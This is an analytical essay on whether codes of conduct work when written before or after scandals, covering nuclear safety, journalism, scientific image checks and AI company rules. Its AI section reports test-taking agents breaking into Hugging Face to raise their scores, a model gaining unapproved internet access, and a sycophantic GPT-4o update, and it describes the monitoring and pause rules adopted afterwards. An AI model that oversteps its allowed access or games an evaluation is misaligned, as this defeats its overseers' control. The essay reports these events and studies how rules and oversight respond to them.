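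James Ellis, a former president of INPO, listed numerical grades and insurance rates among the reasons it works. A bad grade could therefore cost a utility money as well as embarrass its chief executive. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that insurers still refer to INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

INPO is also connected to the licensing system. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that licenses reactors, has a rule on staff training that utilities meet through programmes INPO accredits. According to INPO's Jeff Place in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), five people decide each accreditation, and three must come from outside the nuclear utilities. The NRC checks the process every year. Its inspectors at each plant must also read INPO's evaluations,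 though in 1991 they could not keep copies or use them as a basis for regulatory action.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why the regulator mattered. INPO found 431 shortfalls there, 141 of them in how staff did their jobs. Its president, Zack Pate, warned the owner that nothing would improve until the company's leadership acknowledged the need for change, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group. The group's *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom* quotes Pate calling the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". But it took an NRC order, on 31 March 1987, to shut down both reactors.

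According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and it gained more authority after a review by senior executives.

Most people who have studied INPO think it succeeded. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's 1994 book based on more than a hundred interviews, describes a transformation in how utilities ran their plants. Camacho cites 1998 research from MIT that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten its targets for reducing serious events every year since 2020, although INPO set those targets and produced the figures, and the chief executives of its members sit on its board.

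The United States has also had no comparable accident since 1979. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because serious reactor accidents are rare in any case. The utilities had other reasons to improve. Place estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, and the NRC had tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

The comparison with Responsible Care still suggests that consequences matter, though the industries differ in other ways. King and Lenox point out that INPO had fewer companies to watch, that regulation limited competition among them, and that the NRC stood behind it as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

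Camacho reports that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" and has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer government inspections. This is worrying because, if INPO's influence partly depends on the NRC, weakening the NRC may weaken INPO too. Some newcomers may also stay outside INPO. In April 2026, only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers.

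### Separating a code's effect from a scandal's

Every American nuclear utility joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members the way economists did for chemical plants. The effect of a newsroom's code is also hard to isolate, because a scandal can prompt other changes at the same time. Suppose a newspaper is caught printing a faked photograph. Within a month the editor dismisses the photographer, rival papers cover the story, the picture desk starts asking for original files, and the paper publishes a new code. If staff then fake fewer pictures, any of these could be the reason. The same problem makes the World Press Photo exclusions hard to interpret.

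Timing makes a new ethics code look more effective than it is. Organisations usually write one after an unusually bad year, and the following year tends to be more ordinary with or without a new code.

Even comparing newspapers that have a code with those that don't can mislead, because newspapers choose whether to adopt one. The code will look useless if the worst offenders adopt it for protection, as the dirtier chemical companies seem to have done, and it will get credit for existing good habits if the most conscientious newspapers adopt it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger make the same point about Responsible Care, where nobody could know in advance whether the bias would make the program look better or worse.

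A picture agency with many bureaus could run a much better test. After a scandal, it would give the new code to a random half of its bureaus at once and to the rest a year later. All the bureaus would have heard about the scandal and the dismissal, and would use the same cameras and software. The agency would also pick half of each group for surprise checks of original files, to separate the effect of the written rules from the effect of enforcing them. At the end, analysts would compare pictures published before and after the change with their originals, without knowing which bureau each picture came from.

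Even this would be imperfect, because photographers in different bureaus talk to one another and an agency might have too few bureaus to detect a small effect. The larger obstacle is that few managers would leave half their staff without the new rules just after a scandal. Kaptein and Schwartz recommend the less demanding approach of following several companies from before they introduce a code until well afterwards. Only three of the studies they reviewed had followed a company over time.

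### Other uses for a code

Murphy-Hill, whose experiment found no effect, still called it "an admirable thing for ACM to do" to keep its code up to date (NC State, 2018). A code can be worth having for several reasons even if it does not directly change conduct.

One use of a code is to give an employer grounds for dismissal. The *Los Angeles Times* and Ars Technica could both point to existing rules when they dismissed people. Most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, so a code is seldom legally necessary, but it makes the decision easier to defend to colleagues and unions. The experiment by Laczniak and Inderrieden, in which codes worked only with sanctions, suggests that this use matters. But some media lawyers told AJR that a detailed code was like giving the other side in a libel case a manual on how to win.

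Codes can also be used for teaching. The Ethics Resource Center's finding that codes worked better alongside training gives this some support. But the responses of students who recognised the Volkswagen story suggest that teachers might do well to start with the scandal and then introduce the rule.

Writing a code may be useful in itself. In *A conceptual analysis of ethics codes*, Elliott calls the process "intellectually healthy" because it makes practitioners examine their profession critically. The committee that rewrote the Society of Professional Journalists' code would probably agree, but the benefit to the thousands of journalists who did not take part is less obvious. Kaptein and Schwartz found no study that related a code's effect to how it was drafted.

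The most appealing argument is that a code helps a junior employee refuse an order. A photographer told to remove a boat from a picture can say that the rules forbid it, which is easier than calling the editor dishonest. Ford and colleagues tested something close to this in 1982. Participants imagined that their boss had made a serious error in a report that made a break-even project look highly profitable. The boss wanted them to sign the false version and destroy the real figures. Half were told that the company's code granted amnesty to anyone who told the boss's superior the truth, and the other half that the code had no provision for such a case. The two groups' decisions differed by only 3%.

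Kaptein and Schwartz reply that this shows only that the boss had more influence than the code, not that the code had none. That is fair, but a junior employee needs the code when the boss wants something it forbids. According to McNamara and colleagues, Volkswagen's software engineers raised objections with their managers but did not go to the authorities. Someone in their position would probably want to know whether anybody had ever used an amnesty clause and kept their job.

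## Do rules written before a scandal work better?

Codes seem to work best when somebody checks compliance, but timing could matter too. People can take their time writing a rule before a scandal, but afterwards they know exactly what went wrong. Scientific journals allow a fairly direct comparison. The *Journal of Cell Biology* (JCB) began checking images for alterations in 2002, before any public scandal over them in its field. *Science* began doing so in January 2006, the month it retracted two fraudulent papers. JCB's rule seems to have worked well, but probably more because staff applied it to every accepted paper than because it was early.

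### Why JCB started checking

Cell biologists publish many photographs as evidence. A common kind shows a Western blot, a test for particular proteins. Each sample has its own lane, and a band in the lane shows that the protein is present, so erasing a faint band can reverse a result.

JCB began taking submissions electronically in December 2001. One of the first contained PowerPoint images that the staff couldn't use. While reformatting them, managing editor Mike Rossner found that some had been altered. "We decided right then that we were going to monitor all images", Rossner told Tompa in *Finding the false*.

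In *Figure manipulation*, an editorial from September 2002, Rossner (2002) worried that reviewers would miss altered images, because many of them printed the electronic file and read it on paper, where changes that show up on a screen are often invisible. He did not claim that scientists were altering more images than before. From then on, specialists would examine the image files of every accepted paper, and authors would have to send their original data if the specialists had concerns.

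This rule was written in advance, since nobody outside the journal had complained. But its drafters already knew what the problem looked like, because they had found altered images in their own files. Ten years earlier another journal, *Molecular and Cellular Biology*, had told authors to name the hardware and software behind their computer-generated images. That rule was much less useful, because a reader who knows that a figure was processed in Photoshop still doesn't know whether anyone erased a band.

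### What the staff checked and found

*Drawing a line* (Frow, 2012) quotes JCB's rule: "No specific feature within an image may be enhanced, obscured, moved, removed, or introduced." Authors could adjust brightness and contrast across a whole image as long as nothing disappeared, and had to mark the joins if they combined pieces of different images. The rule was stricter in one respect than the Associated Press's rule for news photos, which lets staff remove dust spots. Biologists may not remove a speck, partly because an unexplained mark may turn out to mean something.

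Staff checked figures by adjusting the brightness and contrast in Photoshop, which can reveal the edges of a pasted band. The Chronicle (2008), an American newspaper about universities, reported that this added about 30 minutes to the work on each paper.

A quarter of the papers JCB had accepted since 2002 contained at least one image that broke the guidelines, according to *Now you see it; now you think you see it* (2006), a news agency report. Most authors resolved the problem by sending their originals. Ira Mellman, the journal's editor, said that the authors had committed fraud in 1% of cases. "Fraud" is a stronger word than the procedure justifies. JCB withdraws its acceptance when four editors agree that an alteration calls a paper's conclusions into question, and it does not investigate intent, according to the Royal Society of Biology's *Focus on*.

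The Chronicle reports slightly different counts. By May 2008 the editors had identified 250 papers with questionable figures and rejected 25, or one in ten instead of one in twenty-five. They may not have counted every small breach as questionable. In both versions, most of the alterations did not change the findings, much like the tidied edges and erased light spots in the World Press Photo contest.

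The share of papers with breaches seems to have hardly changed. Frow still gave 25% in 2012, and Cromey (2013) gave 20% to 25% for journals that check figures after acceptance. These may be old estimates that people kept repeating. If they are roughly right, though, scientists kept breaking a published rule for a decade, and JCB's checks changed what it printed much more than how laboratories prepared their figures.

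In December 2008 JCB also launched an online viewer that let readers examine authors' original image files. Uploading the files was voluntary, and by September 2010 just over 20% of papers came with them, Frow reports. The compulsory check covered every accepted paper. JCB introduced both measures without a scandal of its own, so timing can't explain the difference in coverage.

### What *Science* changed after the Hwang papers

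In March 2004 *Science* published a paper in which the South Korean researcher Hwang Woo-suk and his colleagues claimed to have made stem cells from a cloned human embryo. In a second paper, published there in June 2005, they claimed to have made stem cells that matched individual patients. The claims were false, and *Science* retracted both papers on 12 January 2006. Some photographs in the second paper supposedly showed different cell lines but were overlapping pictures of the same colony.

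*Science* adopted JCB's image guidelines and Rossner's methods that same month. *Nature*, *Cell* and two other leading journals still had no system for checking images, according to a *Boston Globe* report carried by TMCnet. Rossner had been warning other editors about the problem, but *Science* acted only after a scandal. Even a scandal doesn't always change a journal's procedures. *Science* had retracted papers by the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön in 2002, but its procedures in 2006 still rested on what a review committee called "an assumption of trust", according to *The Hwang Affair* (2006).

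Three of that committee's six members were from the journal's senior editorial board. *Committee review of stem-cell fraud finds editors followed all rules* (2006) reports that the committee recommended that editors identify "high-risk" papers, such as those with surprising results or likely media and political interest, and examine them more closely. It also recommended that *Science* find out what each author had contributed, publish more of the underlying data, and agree common standards with other leading journals.

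Fodor's *Panel recommends changes at Science* reports that the editor-in-chief, Donald Kennedy, expected perhaps ten high-risk papers a year or fewer. *Science* received about 12,000 submissions in 2005 and accepted about 8%, so the closer scrutiny would cover roughly 1% of the papers it published. Christine Laine, an editor at a medical journal, doubted that anyone could define "high-risk" and thought editors would end up picking whatever looked suspicious. Kennedy said the new procedures would not necessarily have stopped Hwang's papers. He also worried that losing the tradition of trust might harm science more than an occasional retraction would.

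Kennedy had also said that the image checks would not have caught Hwang. Rossner (2007), in *Hwang case review committee misses the mark*, disproved this by adjusting the tones in one image from the 2005 paper. The image supposedly showed four different cell lines, but two of the four pictures were identical. Rossner admitted that if JCB had asked about the duplication, Hwang and his coauthors could have blamed a clerical error and the journal might then have published the paper. But he thought that questions from an editor might have encouraged a whistleblower in Hwang's laboratory to speak up sooner.

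Rossner's main objection was that every paper should meet the same standard. The committee thought it practically impossible to scrutinize every paper closely. That is probably true of a full audit, but checking images takes much less time. At 30 minutes per paper, one person could have checked the roughly 960 papers that *Science* accepted in 2005 in about twelve weeks. By early 2007 Rossner counted *Science* among the few journals that routinely checked images, though Frow later described its system as spot checks.

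Many other journals had copied JCB's rules into their instructions to authors without checking whether anyone followed them. Rossner called this a fraud on the scientific community, because readers would assume that the papers met the standard. *Nature* had begun checking one paper per issue, which he compared to Russian roulette.

### Did journals that checked have fewer problems?

The best evidence comes from *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (Bik, Casadevall and Fang, 2016). Bik checked the images in 20,621 papers, published in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014, for pictures reused as if they showed different experiments, and her two colleagues had to agree on each case. They found duplicates in 3.8% of the papers. Some were probably honest mistakes, but in at least half of the problem papers the authors had shifted, rotated or altered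 the picture, which is harder to do by accident.

JCB had one of the lowest rates, at 0.3%, and the *International Journal of Oncology* had the highest, at 12.4%. The survey also suggests that JCB acted at the right time. Fewer than 2% of papers had duplicates up to 2002, but the share rose to 3.6% in 2003 and stayed near or above 4% afterwards. Part of that rise may not be real, because older figures often had a lower resolution that could hide alterations.

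Bik and colleagues are probably right to think JCB's checks worked, but JCB's figure depends on very few cases. Apart from one very large journal, they examined between 77 and 1,070 papers per journal, so JCB's 0.3% means between one and three papers, too few for a useful comparison of JCB before and after 2002. JCB may also print fewer images per paper than some other journals, or attract more careful authors. Authors with something to hide may submit elsewhere, which would improve JCB's record without improving science.

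*Molecular and Cellular Biology*, the journal with the 1992 rule, is a less encouraging case. The Scientist's *Study* reports that about 6% of 960 papers from the journal contained duplicated images. According to The Scientist, the journal had been checking submissions for years by then, although some of the 960 papers may predate the checks. Staff who look for pasted bands may also miss a whole picture that appears twice.

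Newer surveys have found higher rates in some fields. In 2025, *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* reported problems in 40% of papers on a type of bleeding around the brain, and found that publishers had corrected few of them. It lists other surveys with results from 4% to more than 25%. The higher figures don't show that the problem is growing, because the surveys covered different fields and journals and did not all look for the same things. The surveys also don't compare journals that check images with journals that don't.

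### Generated figures

Journals now also receive figures made with generative AI. In 2025, *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* explained why the American Society for Microbiology had begun using software to screen images. One reason was paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers. They have long reused old images, and some now use AI-generated ones.

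Older detection methods can miss generated figures. JCB's staff looked for the edges of pasted bands, and Bik looked for repeated pictures. A generated blot has no pasted edges and doesn't have to repeat anything, so software that compares it with published images may find no match. Editors can still ask for the original data, but a paper mill could generate that too.

There seems to be no reliable estimate of how many published figures are generated with AI. Such figures also make duplicates a worse measure of honesty. If a survey in a few years finds fewer duplicates, authors may have become more careful, or cheats may have switched from copying figures to generating them. New rules would not help much, since fabricating data was already misconduct, but journals need better ways to detect it.

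### The icon that few publishers wanted

An early proposal in photojournalism failed. In 1994 Fred Ritchin, who taught at New York University, designed an icon called "not-a-lens", which Visura describes as a small square with a circle inside. A slash through the circle marked a picture that was not a straight camera image.

Newspapers and magazines would have had to print the icon next to their pictures. Ritchin hoped they would want to protect the public's belief in photographs, which he called "the goose that lays the golden egg". Honest photographers also benefited from that belief. One photographed models on top of New York buildings, sometimes in high winds, and his friends complimented his Photoshop skills. But Ritchin recalled that "few really cared with the exception of the NPPA", which did not publish the newspapers and magazines.

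Incentives were probably the main obstacle. News organisations that banned changes to the content of photographs had few altered pictures to mark, and Campbell later found that news organisations generally had such bans. The magazines that did alter pictures would have had to print a warning on covers meant to attract buyers. And a picture without the icon reassures readers only if nearly every publisher marks its altered ones, so the first magazine to use the icon would have looked less honest than competitors that did not use it. Labels for AI-generated content face the same problem.

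A lack of scandal does not explain why the icon failed. People had been arguing about altered covers since the 1980s, so the proposal was early only in that most people did not yet own a digital camera. TIME's darkened portrait of O.J. Simpson, which also appeared in 1994, was the kind of picture the icon was meant for, but the outrage over the portrait did not persuade publishers to adopt the icon.

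### The argument over early and late rules

A profession can write a detailed rule before the public hears of a problem, provided that someone on the inside has noticed it and is willing to say so. The usual objection to early rules is that they are vague, because nobody knows yet which abuses will matter. This is true of the 1992 rule about naming software and of the NPPA's 1990 statement, which did not list the adjustments a photographer could make. JCB's rule was much more precise, probably because its staff had already seen altered figures. Even JCB left editors to settle the hardest question, whether a change affects how readers interpret the data, case by case.

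Critics also object that nobody feels obliged to obey a rule when nothing has gone wrong yet. That was true of the icon and largely true of JCB's voluntary viewer. It mattered less for JCB's main rule, because scientists need publications and the journal could refuse their papers whether or not there had been a scandal.

Supporters of writing rules after a scandal argue that outrage gets them adopted, and this is well supported. JCB had been describing its method in public for more than three years before *Science* adopted it. Their other claim, that experience makes the rules specific, is doubtful. The specific part of what *Science* did came from JCB, while the idea that came out of the Hwang affair, a category of high-risk papers, was so vague that Laine could not see how to apply it.

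Rules written after a scandal also tend to target the abuse that prompted them, as this one did. Its criteria for high-risk papers were surprising results, media attention and political interest, which describe Hwang's papers almost perfectly. Yet Bik and colleagues found duplicated images somewhat less often in the most-cited journals. An ordinary cancer study in a minor journal is more likely to contain one, and it would not count as high-risk. The committee could reply that a fake in *Science* does more harm. That is a reasonable defence of extra checks there, but not of weaker checks elsewhere.

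Rules written after a scandal come too late to prevent the harm it has already done. Hwang's first paper went unretracted for 22 months, during which other scientists could have spent time and money trying to build on it.

### Why famous scandals are a poor sample

Most comparisons of early and late rules start from well-known scandals. This is unfair to early rules, because when they work there is usually nothing to report. By 2008 JCB had rejected 25 papers because altered images affected their conclusions, and none of those papers is famous. If JCB had published one and a newspaper had exposed it, the case might now be in textbooks, along with whatever rule the journal wrote afterwards.

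Early rules that fail are easy to overlook too. People still know about the 1994 icon partly because Ritchin kept talking about it, and other proposals may have been forgotten. JCB's success is also unusually well documented because Rossner spent years promoting it to other editors. Nobody knows whether the forgotten cases would make early rules look better or worse.

A fairer study would start with a list of journals instead of a list of scandals. It would record when and why each journal began checking images, then count duplicated images in papers published before and after. Bik and colleagues have already examined papers from 16 journals across all twenty years, which would be a good start, although few journals were checking images before 2006.

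## Which AI norms followed incidents, and which came first?

AI companies have had only a few years to write rules about their own conduct, and they wrote some before incidents and some after. In most of the well-known incidents, a rule or general standard already covered the conduct, and the company responded by adding a check, much as the BBC added training in 2007. The clearest exception is OpenAI, which wrote detailed rules for containing its models after some of them broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

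### Google's edited Gemini demonstration

A misleading demonstration is the closest thing in AI to an altered news picture. On 6 December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini model with a video in which someone showed it objects, asked questions aloud and got quick answers. Google's staff had actually given Gemini typed messages and still images from the footage, according to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*. In one scene a person squeezes a rubber duck, and Gemini seems to work out from the squeak what it is made of. Gemini had been given a still image of the duck and text saying that it squeaked when squeezed.

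Google had disclosed some of this. Kelley Drye, an American law firm, noted that the video opened with the words "Sequences shortened throughout". In a description below the video, partly hidden behind a "more" button, Google said it had reduced the delays and shortened Gemini's answers. Google did not say in either notice that the model had not seen the video or heard the questions. It explained that in a separate blog post, which many viewers probably never read.

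Fortune (2023) reported that Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, told a conference the video was "completely real" because all the prompts and responses were real. That is hard to reconcile with the scene in which the person puts down a map and asks Gemini to think of a game. Gemini seems to invent one about guessing countries from clues, but Google's staff had described the game in the actual prompt and supplied examples of a right and a wrong answer.

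Google already knew that a product video should be accurate, and it does not seem to have announced a new rule after an inquiry into its Gemini video. In 2024 the National Advertising Division, part of the American advertising industry's system of self-regulation, asked whether the video accurately showed Gemini's responses and their speed. Google agreed to remove the video from search results but kept it available alongside a blog post. BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024) says that the inquiry was part of routine monitoring and that the division did not rule on the merits.

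The outcome resembles the British rule on reconstructions, since Google could keep showing the scene as long as it included an explanation. But reaching that outcome took nine months, and the launch was long over by then.

### Meta's special version of Llama 4

Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, ranks AI models by the votes of visitors, who ask a question and pick the better of two unnamed models' answers. In April 2025 a version of Meta's new model, Llama 4, reached second place. Meta had called this version "experimental" and tuned it to appeal to voters. The version released for public download lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Some photographers had made a similar mistake, or used a similar excuse, when they sent World Press Photo a picture they had processed for a gallery.

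Meta said it was experimenting with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that no rule specifically banned customised models. LMArena, which ran the site, said in a statement reproduced in Willison (2025) that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It released the results of more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the public version to the site, and promised to update its policy.

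LMArena already had a rule that came close to covering Meta's entry. It said in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it had always published scores only for publicly available models. But someone at Meta could have read that rule and thought in good faith that a version marked "experimental" was acceptable. The stricter wording that followed is therefore largely reactive, and LMArena said that Meta's entry prompted the update.

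Arena's policy as of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), lets a company list a model's score shortly before the model's full release. The company must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. The released model is used to check the tested one, much as a photography contest uses an original file to check an entry.

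### Private tests on the leaderboard

Later in April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticised a wider practice. It examined two million contests involving 243 models and found that Chatbot Arena let companies test unreleased versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions before Llama 4.

This can raise a score by luck alone. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, but the random mix of voters and questions typically moves each score about five points up or down. On average, the version with the highest score will then look about ten points better than it is.

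Singh and colleagues also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models that anyone can download had received less than a third combined. A company can use this data to train its models to suit the site's voters. The researchers acknowledged that most of them worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

LMArena disputed several of the claims. It put the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks as people vote on the released model. It also said that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that helping companies find their best model was good. That defence is reasonable if the company then releases the version that did best, but Meta had not done so.

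LMArena accepted some of the criticism. After Singh and colleagues found that it had silently retired 205 models while officially listing only 47, it began keeping a public list of retired models in June 2025. It also began marking a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people had voted on the released version. In its mid-2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, but in the April 2026 policy it promises to share only "portions of our data".

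Singh and colleagues had also wanted Arena to publish every private score and limit private versions, perhaps to three at a time. Arena adopted neither proposal. A later version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several versions before release. Arena responded more firmly to what Meta had been caught doing than to the practice its critics most wanted to end.

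### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy when the company released a sycophantic update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained the model on, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly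 off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update.

Afterwards OpenAI began adding such a test. It also said it would block a launch over problems of personality, reliability or deception, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. Until then, the tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but the incident gave the company a reason to use such research when deciding whether to release a model.

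Outsiders can't easily tell whether the new check has become established practice. If OpenAI blocks an update because testers find it too flattering, the public normally won't hear about it. Applying the check is also commercially awkward, because users had liked the update it was meant to stop.

### OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to score higher on the test. OpenAI did not know about the break-in while it was happening, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI later published a 37-page account and asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse a week of the events.

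OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced new rules on 18 August and gave two reasons for urgency. One was the break-in, and the other was preliminary evidence that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's existing policy on severe risks. Some of the measures follow from one reason and some from both.

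The break-in led directly to the first halt. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running on research systems where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. Its staff then reviewed each project to decide which could resume. Over the following weeks, the company also began to isolate risky research more strictly from the internet and from its other systems.

The break-in also exposed a gap in monitoring. OpenAI had mainly monitored internal use of its frontier models and their reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries tasks and earns rewards for good results. It did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. The new rules require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models above a certain level of capability. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying.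 If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

That rule is the clearest example of a reactive rule among these AI cases, because OpenAI had not previously required such monitoring in every case and cited the incident when it announced the change. The rule is also specific enough that an auditor with access to the logs could check whether staff followed it.

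OpenAI took some of the other measures because of Astra's abilities. On 7 August it decided that the model might have reached the Critical level, and it then required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, not just in training and evaluations. Both reasons led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release, and to postpone its largest planned training run.

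Other work had begun before July. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that the company was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk, and that it would set up a council of outside security specialists. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices matched new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI also said it was building on research already under way when it demanded stronger evidence of good behaviour during training.

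The August measures did not prevent another lapse. OpenAI again halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. During that halt, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. In November, OpenAI said that its frontier training now ran without live internet access and that it could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

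A lapse within five weeks of the announcement suggests the controls were not yet adequate, although OpenAI had said in August that it was still putting them in place. But this time the company noticed the lapse and stopped work, which is better than what happened in July.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers, so there will be pressure to do less of it. The monitoring also relies partly on the reasoning that models write down as they work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI acknowledged that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's motives.

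### Frontier safety frameworks

The Preparedness Framework is one of the frontier safety frameworks, the main rules that AI companies have written in advance of incidents. In each one, a company describes dangerous things a future model might be able to do, such as carrying out serious cyberattacks, and sets a threshold for each. It then says what safeguards it will need before releasing a model that crosses a threshold or, in some cases, before developing that model further. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023. At a summit in Seoul the following year, other companies promised to write their own.

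Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's text dates from 2023, when many of the concerns were theoretical. The text still affected the company's actions in August 2026. OpenAI had already defined a Critical level of cyber capability, so it had grounds to tighten security around Astra without waiting for Astra to harm anyone.

The framework was less useful for the break-in itself, because it had not led OpenAI to monitor all its evaluations. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework and needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" it. A company that writes its own framework can change the thresholds, and it also decides whether its models have crossed them. The *Journal of Cell Biology* also decided cases itself, but it was judging other people's papers and had less to lose by rejecting one.

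Anthropic argued in a 186-page risk report in August that it did not need to stop work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web. By early September it had announced a partial pause of its own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

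In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to announce a longer delay. The company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

There is no particular reason to doubt that, but the delay came after four months of argument about the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the break-in had shaken even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading supporter of fast development. Senior people at Anthropic had signed an open letter asking companies to coordinate their pace. An incident at a competitor can change what a company is willing to do, even if the company has had no incident of its own.

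Amodei's delay is also a decision about one model, not a rule for all of them. Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research more capable ones is closer to a rule, although the company calls it an experiment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

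### The European code on labels

On 10 June 2026 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content, written by independent experts. It sets out steps for meeting the labelling duties in the EU's AI Act, which cover deepfakes (realistic fake images, sound or video) and some AI-generated text. Those duties apply from 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026).

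A company that ignores the European Commission's code of practice still has to obey the law. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary, predicts that the code will become an important reference point for showing compliance. Companies therefore have much more reason to follow it than publishers had to use Fred Ritchin's 1994 icon for altered photographs, which they could ignore without consequence.

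The European Commission's code on AI-generated content is only loosely a rule written before an incident. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, quotes its stated aim, which is to support trustworthy AI and the EU's internal market while protecting people's health and safety. The aim doesn't mention a scandal, but people had been arguing about deepfakes for years before June 2026. The code is therefore best compared with the National Press Photographers Association's 1990 statement, which also responded mainly to a technology.

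### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

Companies also made voluntary commitments on AI before any law required them to. Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023, eight more companies followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, and help people tell when AI made a picture or a recording.

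Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies. They used only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company and agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple did worst with 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, which is also good advertising. On protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give 22.9% for this average, but their scores for individual companies imply 17%.)

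A zero means the researchers found no published evidence, so a company may have kept a promise without saying so. Only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. But the scoring was generous where the promises were vague. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child protection groups, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents child sexual exploitation from being detected.

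The scores do not show whether the commitments changed what companies did. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already matched the commitments more closely. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, raised the same problem.

In 2024, *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatory companies what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on testing and on marking AI content, but less on sharing information and reporting to the public.

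### Do platforms label generated content?

Companies scored best on their commitment to mark generated content. The eight that made image, video or sound models averaged 84%. But Wang and colleagues awarded points for work such as building marking tools and helping to develop shared standards, so a company could earn full marks even if social media users never saw a label.

For an audit published in October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, put up 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of the posts, or 33%. Pinterest did best, with 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tools.

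Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings. They declined to comment on the record, but said labelling was a work in progress and would improve. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI did not respond.

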